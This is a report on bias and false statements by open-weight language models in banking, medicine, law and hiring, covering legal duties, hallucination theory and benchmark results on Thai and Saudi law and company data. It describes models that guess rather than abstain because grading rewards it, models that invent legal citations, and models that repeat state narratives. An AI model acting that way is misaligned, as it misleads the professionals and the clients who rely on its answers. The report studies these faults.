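# Bias and Factual Errors in Open-Weight Language Models Used in Finance, Medicine, Law and Hiring

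## Open-weight models in regulated work and the errors at issue

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next words in a passage. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the weights online, so that anyone can download them and run the model. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, and models from Mistral and DeepSeek. Proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers pay to send them prompts.

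Banks, hospitals, law firms and recruiters use both open-weight and proprietary models, and two kinds of error do particular damage there. A model may treat people or firms differently for reasons that should not count, and it may state things that are false or that its source does not support. Proprietary models make these errors too, but a hospital that runs a downloaded model has no vendor watching for them.

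### What is open and what is not

Developers of open-weight models release the weights but not necessarily the training data, source code or training methods, and their licences may restrict commercial use, as Gillin (2026) notes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. A fully open-source model also comes with its data and code, so an outsider can search the training text for the origin of a fault. A bank that has only the weights can test how the model behaves and inspect its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, but cannot look up what the model was trained on. Many writers use "open-source" for both kinds of model. The CFA Institute's *Practical Guide for LLMs in the Financial Industry*, for instance, lists Llama under that heading.

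Open-weight models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion, according to Gillin. The smallest run on an ordinary computer. The largest need data-centre hardware, which many firms rent, so "self-hosted" can mean a private cloud as well as hardware on the firm's premises.

### Why regulated firms use them, and how many do

Confidentiality is the reason for using open-weight models that is most specific to regulated work. A firm that calls a proprietary model usually has to send client files or patient notes to another company. The CFA Institute notes that a firm using a downloaded model can keep the data on its own premises or in its private cloud. Hospitals have the same motive. Despraz, Galland-Decker and colleagues tested six small models, of 1 to 24 billion parameters, on clinical tasks because privacy and scale were obstacles to using larger ones.

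Cost and the freedom to adapt a model also matter. In a guide whose examples date from about 2024, the CFA Institute puts the cost of a light round of fine-tuning at under $300. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, usually specialised, dataset, such as a bank's own credit memos. A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. The vendor of a proprietary model can update or retire a version that a bank has spent months validating, and the bank then has to start again.

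Firm figures on the adoption of open-weight models are harder to find than reasons for it. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models were "already widely used across the American economy" and that much of this use was hard to track. They attributed the adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best proprietary systems. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

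None of the three companies is a bank or a hospital, and the chairmen were arguing for restrictions, so their report is weak evidence about regulated work. It is more useful for showing how these models end up in other companies' products. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays from the report that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, and that one assistant built this way handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. This saves them money but leaves them no contract under which to demand test results. The chairmen add that a firm can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. A clinic that buys a note-taking tool may therefore be running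 an open-weight model without knowing it.

Vercel runs a gateway that routes developers' requests to many models. Gillin cites Vercel figures showing that open-weight models' share of this traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The share is measured in tokens, which are fragments of text, so a few heavy users can change it a lot.

In finance, by contrast, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and partners, found that 76% of firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek figure may include firms that don't host the models themselves, since DeepSeek also sells access to models on its own servers. 39% of traditional institutions relied on local cloud or on-premises systems, compared with 23% of newer financial technology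 firms, so more of the older institutions have systems that could host a downloaded model. At the largest banks, OpenAI's share of disclosed uses fell from about half to about a third by the end of 2025, but Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals* lists Anthropic and Google, which both sell proprietary models, among the gainers.

NVIDIA's *State of AI in Financial Services* reports a higher figure, with 84% of respondents rating open-source software moderately to extremely important to their AI strategy. But NVIDIA sells the chips that self-hosting firms need, and respondents who rate the software important may not use it. On this evidence, open-weight models are a minority choice in finance, used alongside proprietary ones. The evidence for recruitment is mostly testimony. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at the Japanese staffing company Recruit, write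 in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) that hiring software increasingly relies on open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

### What the institution takes on

A vendor of a proprietary model makes most of the technical decisions before the customer arrives. An institution that hosts its own has to make them itself:

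- Which size to run. Smaller models cost less and answer faster, but they generally hold fewer facts.
- At what precision. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. Stored as 4-bit numbers, the same weights take 35 gigabytes. This is quantization.
- What the prompt contains: the standing instructions, and any documents that the system fetches and places there before the model answers, a step known as retrieval.
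- Whether to fine-tune, and on whose records. A lender that trains a model on its past decisions also trains it on whatever bias those decisions held.
- Which filters to put around the model. Vendors often screen prompts and answers with separate software, and a download of the weights does not normally include it.
- How to test the result, and how often to repeat the test.

Quantization and fine-tuning can both change a model's errors, so a published score for the original model is not enough to predict how the hospital's altered copy will behave. Testing is also the easiest step to skip. About two-thirds of the financial firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed did not monitor their AI for bias, although 70% counted hallucinations and unreliable outputs among the top risks. Those answers cover all kinds of AI, including proprietary models.

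US bank supervisors have somewhat loosened their expectations for managing model risk. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* describes their revised guidance as more flexible and principles-based, which gives banks more say in what testing is adequate.

### False statements and abstention

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. The word covers two errors with different remedies. A recall error is a false answer that the model gives from memory, with no document supplied. A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied document does not support. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. The cases below are invented.

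| | Recall error | Faithfulness error | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Asked how long a US lender has to notify an applicant of its decision on a completed application, the model answers 60 days. The general rule is 30. | The annual report gives net debt of $4.2 billion; the model's summary gives $2.4 billion. | Asked for a borrower's debt ratio without the accounts, the model replies that it cannot tell. |
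| Medicine | The model describes amoxicillin as safe for a patient with a penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin is a penicillin. | The notes record that the patient stopped taking aspirin; the discharge letter lists it as current. | Asked for a child's dose with no weight given, the model declines to name one. |
| Law | The model cites a judgment that does not exist. | The contract requires 90 days' notice; the summary puts it at 30. | Asked whether a higher court has since reversed a ruling, the model replies that it does not know. |

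A statement can be true and still be a faithfulness error. If a discharge letter mentions diabetes and the patient does have diabetes, but the notes never say so, the letter is unfaithful because a doctor could not verify the diagnosis from the notes. Models can still hallucinate when they use retrieval. Having a text to work from makes recall errors less likely, but it also makes faithfulness errors possible.

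Abstention complicates comparisons between models, because a model that declines every question never hallucinates but is useless. Suppose that model A answers all of 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, while model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong and abstains on the other 40. A table that ranks models by accuracy alone would put A first. If instead each correct answer scores 1, each abstention 0 and each wrong answer −*c*, A scores 70 − 30*c* and B scores 55 − 5*c*. The scores are equal at *c* = 0.6, and B is the better model at any higher penalty. For drug doses or court filings, the penalty should surely be far higher than 0.6.

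### Unequal treatment, unequal outcomes and proxies

Unequal treatment means a model decides two cases differently because of a characteristic that should not count, such as race, sex or age. Researchers look for it with a matched-case audit. They give the model two cases that are identical except for a cue to group membership, often the applicant's name, and compare the outputs.

Suppose a model evaluates 1,000 such pairs of loan applications. It makes the same decision for both versions in 940 pairs, approves only the version with the white-sounding name in 40, and approves only the version with the Black-sounding name in 20. The gap in approval rates is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. Only the 60 discordant pairs, those whose two versions received different decisions, contribute to this gap. Some of the 60 may not reflect bias, since a model can change its answer when given the same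 prompt again. The noise floor is the rate at which that happens.

An unequal outcome is a difference in results between groups, whatever the cause. US lawyers call it disparate impact when a seemingly neutral practice produces an unequal outcome without adequate justification. Under the former official commentary on US credit rules, quoted in Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a lender could be liable without intending to discriminate, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

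A screening model that marks down every gap in an employment history would apply the same standard to all applicants but still reject more women, because women more often stop work to care for children. A matched-case audit that swaps only the names would miss this disparity, which can be detected only from the model's results on a realistic pool of applicants.

A proxy is a detail, such as a neighbourhood, college or year of graduation, that signals a protected characteristic without stating it. Deleting the race field from a form does little to hide race if the address remains. Proxies are harder to control with language models than with older scoring software because language models read free text, and a CV or a doctor's letter is full of such details.

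### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for unequal outcomes in employee selection. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result below 0.8 is treated as a flag. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe such a result as prima facie evidence of adverse impact, which the employer must then answer by showing that the selection method is related to the job.

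If an employer selects 45% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, which the rule flags. If the rates are 48% and 50%, the ratio is 0.96, which the rule does not flag.

The ratio does not account for sample size. With 20 applicants in each group, selection rates of 45% and 60% mean 9 and 12 people selected, a difference that chance would often produce. The gap between 48% and 50% could also easily be due to chance with 1,000 people in each group. With 10,000 in each group, a gap that wide would arise by chance about once in 200 times if the true rates were equal, so it is very probably real. The gap reaches the usual 5% significance threshold at about 4,800 people per group. A model that screens applicants for hundreds of employers will soon have screened that many, and a small real gap can then affect many people while still passing the rule.

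The ratio also obscures differences in rejection rates when selection rates are high. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.89 and passes, although it rejects the second group twice as often.

### The legal duties

The main statute in US lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars discrimination in any part of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued on 22 April and effective on 21 July, deletes the "effects test", which had applied disparate impact to credit since the 1970s, and states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major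 Regulation B Overhaul*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision before adopting the rule and had turned to direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Lawsuits in two courts challenge the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington on 27 May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal district court in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

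Intentional discrimination remains unlawful. If a model gives different scores to files that are identical except for the applicant's name, how far the lender "intended" this is an open legal question. The lender is plainly in a worse position than one whose model shows a statistical gap with a business reason, and its position is worse still if it saw the test results and kept using the model. Mortgages are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015.

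A US lender that denies credit must still give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, and the reasons must be the ones that actually led to the denial. A factual error in the explanation can therefore become a problem under discrimination law. A language model will readily write a plausible reason for a denial, but nothing guarantees that this reason determined the score.

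The text of employment law has changed less, but its enforcement has changed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and separate statutes cover age and disability. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal that. However, Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* identifies the same order as the source of the credit change. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits, as those in the litigation against the software company Workday have done.

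New York City goes further than federal law by requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no pass mark. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement ineffective.

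The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by use, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, pricing life and health insurance, triaging emergency patients and helping courts to research and interpret the law. A law firm's own research assistant is not on the list. For listed uses, the Act requires documented risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, so a firm should check the consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

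The Act's exemption for free and open-source AI does not cover high-risk systems. A bank that builds a credit scorer on a downloaded model and puts it into service under its own name counts as the system's provider and has all of a provider's duties, even though another company trained the model.

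## Tests of what models know without documents

Researchers look for recall errors by asking a model questions with known answers and giving it no documents. In a small example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

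The model lacked the fact but answered anyway. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains these two faults separately. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and the final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Why training produces false statements

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign probabilities to texts based on a very large sample of real writing. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to false statements even if every sentence in the sample is true.

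Their proof goes through an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random, and sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

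generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small for most facts. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures calibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score by scaling those probabilities up or down. When both terms are small, a model's error rate in generation is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. If a fact follows no pattern and never appears in the training text, the model can only guess when sorting, so its sorting error is close to one half and the lower limit on its generation error is close to 1.

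Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because both follow patterns. Birthdays, case numbers and the 1996 revenue of a small manufacturer do not. For such arbitrary facts, the theory gives a more specific lower bound: a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times. The reasoning comes from an estimator by Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, should expect about one in five further sightings to be of a new species. Similarly, the share of facts seen once indicates how many facts the training text has missed.

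The largest correction to the floor in the 2025 version is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It lowers the floor by about 12 percentage points when N is a million, but by only half a point when N is a billion. The theorem also assumes that facts are unrelated to each other and that each can be written in only one way. A bank usually can't calculate the floor for the model it uses, because the developer hasn't released the training text.

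Some errors have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the answer was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model of the task, partly because language models process text in fragments rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D.

### When guessing pays

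The theorems apply to pretraining. Developers could teach the model to abstain in later training, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the way the field grades models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

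A penalty for wrong answers, like the *c* in the earlier comparison of models A and B, changes the incentive. Set it at t/(1 − t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. If a model is 60% sure of a filing deadline, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where wrong answers have no penalty and any chance of being right gives answering a positive expected score.

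Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that models can adjust. They tested this on 4,326 short factual questions with four proprietary models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and no open-weight ones. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also argue that benchmarks affect developers' incentives, but they have not shown that developers would train models differently if the scoring changed.

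### AA-Omniscience: knowledge and guessing measured separately

In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including business, health and law. The company says a language-model agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

The benchmark has three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The index adds 1 for each correct answer, subtracts 1 for each wrong one (the penalty for t = 0.5) and ignores abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which includes abstentions and partly correct answers. It is therefore different from the share of a model's answers that are wrong.

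A model can therefore become more accurate while its hallucination rate gets worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, accuracy rose from 33% to 46% and the hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. Out of 100 questions, K2.6 failed to answer 67 correctly and gave false answers to 39% of those, or about 26. K3 failed to answer 54 correctly and gave false answers to 51% of those, or about 28. The number of false answers barely changed, but the rate rose because K3 correctly answered many questions on which K2.6 had abstained, which left fewer questions in the denominator.

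Which model is safer depends on how the user uses the answers. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 44% of the answers K2.6 gave were false, compared with 37% for K3. A clinician therefore has more reason to trust an answer from K3, although neither model deserves much trust on these questions.

The table gives results for open-weight models between April and July 2026. Artificial Analysis published the index and the hallucination rate. The split per 100 questions is calculated from those two figures or, for the two Kimi models, from the published accuracy.

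| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 | +18 | 51% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 | +6 | 39% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro (Xiaomi) | 23 | 19 | 58 | +4 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 | 53 | 3 | −10 | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37 | 60 | 3 | −23 | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro answered almost twice as many questions correctly as MiMo V2.5 Pro but scored 14 points lower, because it almost never abstained. Artificial Analysis observed that the two DeepSeek models nearly always respond, even when they don't have the answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 instead of 1, every model in the table would score below zero, and MiMo would roughly tie with Kimi K3, which answered twice as many questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports indices of +20 to +33 for the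 leading proprietary models in the same period.

Developers can change this behaviour without adding knowledge. Moonshot cut the rate from 65% in Kimi K2.5 to 39% in K2.6, and Artificial Analysis attributed the drop to a greater ability to abstain. When DeepSeek updated V4 Flash at the end of July, the model's index rose 7 points to −16, and Artificial Analysis attributed the gain entirely to fewer hallucinations.

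In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so its results are not comparable with those in the table. Claude Fable 5.2, a proprietary model, has the highest score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B has fewer than 2 billion parameters and usually declines to answer when it lacks a fact.

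Artificial Analysis uses a colour scale to compare models with one another within business, health and law. This helps a hospital choose between two models but doesn't show how often either would be wrong about medicine. At the launch in 2025, GPT-5.1 led in business, Grok 4 in health and Claude 4.1 Opus in law, all of them proprietary models. The best model overall may therefore not be the best in a firm's own field.

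The questions are deliberately hard, so a 50% hallucination rate doesn't mean that half of a model's everyday answers are false. Memorised questions are probably not distorting the scores. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original question set, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. The incentive to guess is smaller than it was, but it remains. Raschka notes that AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% of the company's headline Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

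### NitiBench+: 33 models on Thai law

General benchmarks mix well-documented facts with obscure ones. Thai law is harder for most models because far less of their training text discusses it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tests models on 1,670 cases decided by three Thai courts, covering 17 areas of law. A model receives the facts and the date of the decision, and must give a verdict, its reasoning and the sections of law that apply. Three language models grade each answer from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's examination rubric, and the median grade counts. An answer with the wrong verdict can score at most 4.

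The public ranking, as of 13 November 2026, uses 500 unpublished cases and covers 33 models, 20 of them open-weight. Each model takes the test in three settings:

- from memory, with only the question and the date;
- with a tool that searches Thai law as it stood on the date of the decision;
- with the sections that the court relied on already in the prompt.

The difference between the first and last settings shows how much missing knowledge lowers a model's performance. The table gives selected results. All the models in it are open-weight except Claude Fable 5.1.

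| Model | From memory | With search tool | With the court's sections | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (proprietary) | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.18 | 5.48 | 6.04 | 17.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.35 | 4.93 | 5.83 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.66 | 4.57 | 5.16 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.15 | 1.62 | 2.71 | 2.9 |
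| Pathumma 8B | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.70 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 0 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal 30B | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0 |

With the search tool, the best open-weight model scored 6.39 and the best model overall scored 7.78. The gap was much wider when models answered from memory. No open-weight model scored above 3.92, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40, higher than any open-weight model with the tool. Price partly offsets the open-weight models' lower scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 2.4 cents per case, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost more than a dollar.

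Besides knowing less, many open-weight models were worse than the proprietary ones at applying a rule to the facts, which a search tool can't fix. When the models were given the court's sections, the proprietary ones reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers and the open-weight ones in 39% to 79%.

#### Invented citations

Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked the models' citations against a database of Thai statutes and counted a citation as invented if the law or section did not exist. When the models worked from memory, they differed greatly in how often they invented citations.

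| Model | Invented citations |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (proprietary) | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (proprietary) | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (proprietary) | 3 of 3,995 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (proprietary) | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal (proprietary) | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 24.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 37.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 44.3% |
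| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B | 53.0% |

The 33 models together invented 19,815 citations. Of these, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and the rest named a real law but a section it does not contain. Lawyers have already filed invented citations in court. Software could catch them by looking up each reference, but it would miss citations of real sections that have nothing to do with the case. The count also leaves these out, so the true number of bad citations is higher.

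With the search tool, invented citations fell to zero or nearly zero for all the proprietary models and the two DeepSeek models. They stayed common in models that seldom or never used the tool, at 19.2% for Qwen3-8B and 19.4% for OpenThai 2.0 Legal.

#### Who gained from the search tool

The tool raised the scores of 27 models by 0.21 to 2.60 points, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gaining the most. The six models whose scores fell, by 0.08 to 0.31 points, are all open-weight: Qwen3-8B, OpenThai 2.0 Legal and four 8-billion-parameter models trained further on Thai text. Four of the six never called the tool. Typhoon-S called it in about one case in three, and Pathumma called it 2.8 times per case but could not use the results. A law firm that connects a small model to a legal database should therefore check the logs to see whether the model searches it.

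Extra training on Thai or legal text did not make up for this. OpenThai 2.0 Legal scored within 0.05 points of its base model from memory, so the training had added almost no legal knowledge. The base model made 2.9 searches per case and the legal version made none, which lowered the legal version's score by 0.58 points in the search setting. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal scored slightly below GLM 5.3 Flash, the open-weight model it came from, when answering from memory, but it searched more often and scored 0.63 points higher with the search tool.

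#### The wrong version of the law

A court applies the law that was in force at the relevant time. In a 2014 case in the benchmark, a woman died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her old-age payment from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the statute at the time did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that applies the current text to this case gives the wrong answer, that the sister can collect.

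Such changes are common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that Parliament has since amended or repealed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the share is 67.1%.

To measure the effect of using current law instead of the law in force at the time, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the correct sections for all 1,670 cases in both versions. Where the law had not changed, scores differed by 0.01 points. The current version lowered scores by 0.25 points where lawmakers had amended the section, and by 0.79 where they had repealed it and the model had no current text to read. Among the amended sections, the loss averaged 0.45 points in the 428 cases where the amendment changed the relevant rule and zero in the 331 cases where only the wording had changed.

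Ordinary checks of verdicts and section numbers would miss most of this. Agreement with the court's verdicts fell by only 1.6 percentage points on amended law and 4.5 on repealed law, because a model often reached the right result for an outdated or incomplete reason. The section numbers it cited stayed almost as accurate as before. Better models lost more because they relied more on the text they received. Muse Glimmer lost 1.35 points on repealed law. An index of only current law is therefore a poor choice for a dispute about events several years ago.

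Most of the models in the ranking answered each case only once, so small differences between them may be noise. The test may also favour the Claude models near the top, because one Claude model screened the court decisions, another extracted the questions and a third was among the graders. However, the reference answers are the courts' own words, and human annotators reviewed every case. Any such bias would also have little effect on how the open-weight models compare with one another.

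### The same model on a famous law and an obscure one

If models make recall errors because some facts are rare in their training text, a model should do well on a famous law and badly on an obscure one on the same subject. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compares the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The study has 60 questions on each law, all in both Arabic and English. Some ask which article governs a matter, and others have no valid answer. The prompt always allowed the model to reply that no such article exists or that it was unsure.

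OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B identified the applicable article 94% of the time for questions on the GDPR and 7% of the time for questions on the Saudi law. NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-3-Super scored 100% and 13%. The language of the question made little difference, so users would gain little by asking in English. Across all the models tested, including the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash, 89% of responses to GDPR questions with no valid answer correctly indicated that there was none, compared with 50% for the Saudi law.

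The errors were hard to spot. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. The models also gave a confidence figure with each response, and a firm that discarded answers below 0.8 would still let through 91% of the fabricated citations.

Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses because of free-tier limits, and one person checked the reference answers. The gap between the two laws is far too large for either problem to explain. The most likely cause is that one of the laws appears rarely in the training text, although Alrajeh could not measure this directly.

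### Where missing knowledge becomes bias

Models' knowledge of companies is similarly uneven. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the annual revenue of US-listed companies, with 197,011 questions on 17,621 companies from 1980 to 2022. It counted an answer within 10% of the true figure as correct, a figure further off as a hallucination, and a reply without a figure as neither. The study tested two Llama-3 models and two proprietary GPT-4o models on the full set, and DeepSeek-V3 and two other proprietary models on 200 companies per year.

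Llama-3-70B gave the right revenue for 54% of companies in 2017 but for only 6% in 1995, although US companies' filings have been public online since 1995. A tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. If the model had a 20% chance of being right about one company, it would have about a 41% chance for a company with ten times the market value in the same year. It also answered more accurately about companies with more small investors and more readable filings. The researchers report similar effects of year and size for DeepSeek-V3.

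The models were also more likely to give false figures for large companies. A tenfold increase in market value multiplied the odds of a hallucination by about 1.2 for Llama-3-70B and about 1.8 for the smaller Llama-3-8B. The theory of rare facts would suggest the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the models often gave no figure for an obscure company, but produced one for a familiar company even when they did not have that year's number. An analyst can see that a figure is missing and look it up, but is more likely to overlook a false figure for a well-known company.

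So the models treat small and large companies differently without being told to. A credit analyst who uses one to compare borrowers will get less information about the smaller ones, and may judge them less favorably because of it. Shah and colleagues suggest that small companies could get less capital as a result, but the revenue questions don't test that. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably answer more questions correctly, but there would still be less text about small companies to train them on.

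In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at the AI company Domyn paired about 150 US-listed companies with one another and asked Qwen models which company in each pair was the better investment. They repeated each comparison with the order and type of prompt changed, then calculated a confidence score for each company from the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers.

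Size and visibility predicted these scores better than profitability, growth or recent share performance. Higher market value, enterprise value and free cash flow all raised the model's confidence, while risk factors tended to lower it. A company's industry also explained much of the variation. A bank that used such a model to screen investments or borrowers would favour well-known companies, whatever criteria it had given the model. Preferring large companies is not always a mistake, since they fail less often, and discrimination law does not protect company size.

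Proprietary models have similar preferences. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) measured how heavily seven models concentrated their investment recommendations on a few products. Recommendations from the proprietary GPT-3.5-Turbo were the most concentrated, and those from the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B were among the less concentrated.

### State-aligned answers in Chinese models

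Gaps can also come from a developer's choices or from the law it works under. Chinese rules require public AI services to follow the government's position on sensitive subjects. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, reported that three DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on its own servers, so a bank that hosts such a model itself would still have the problem.

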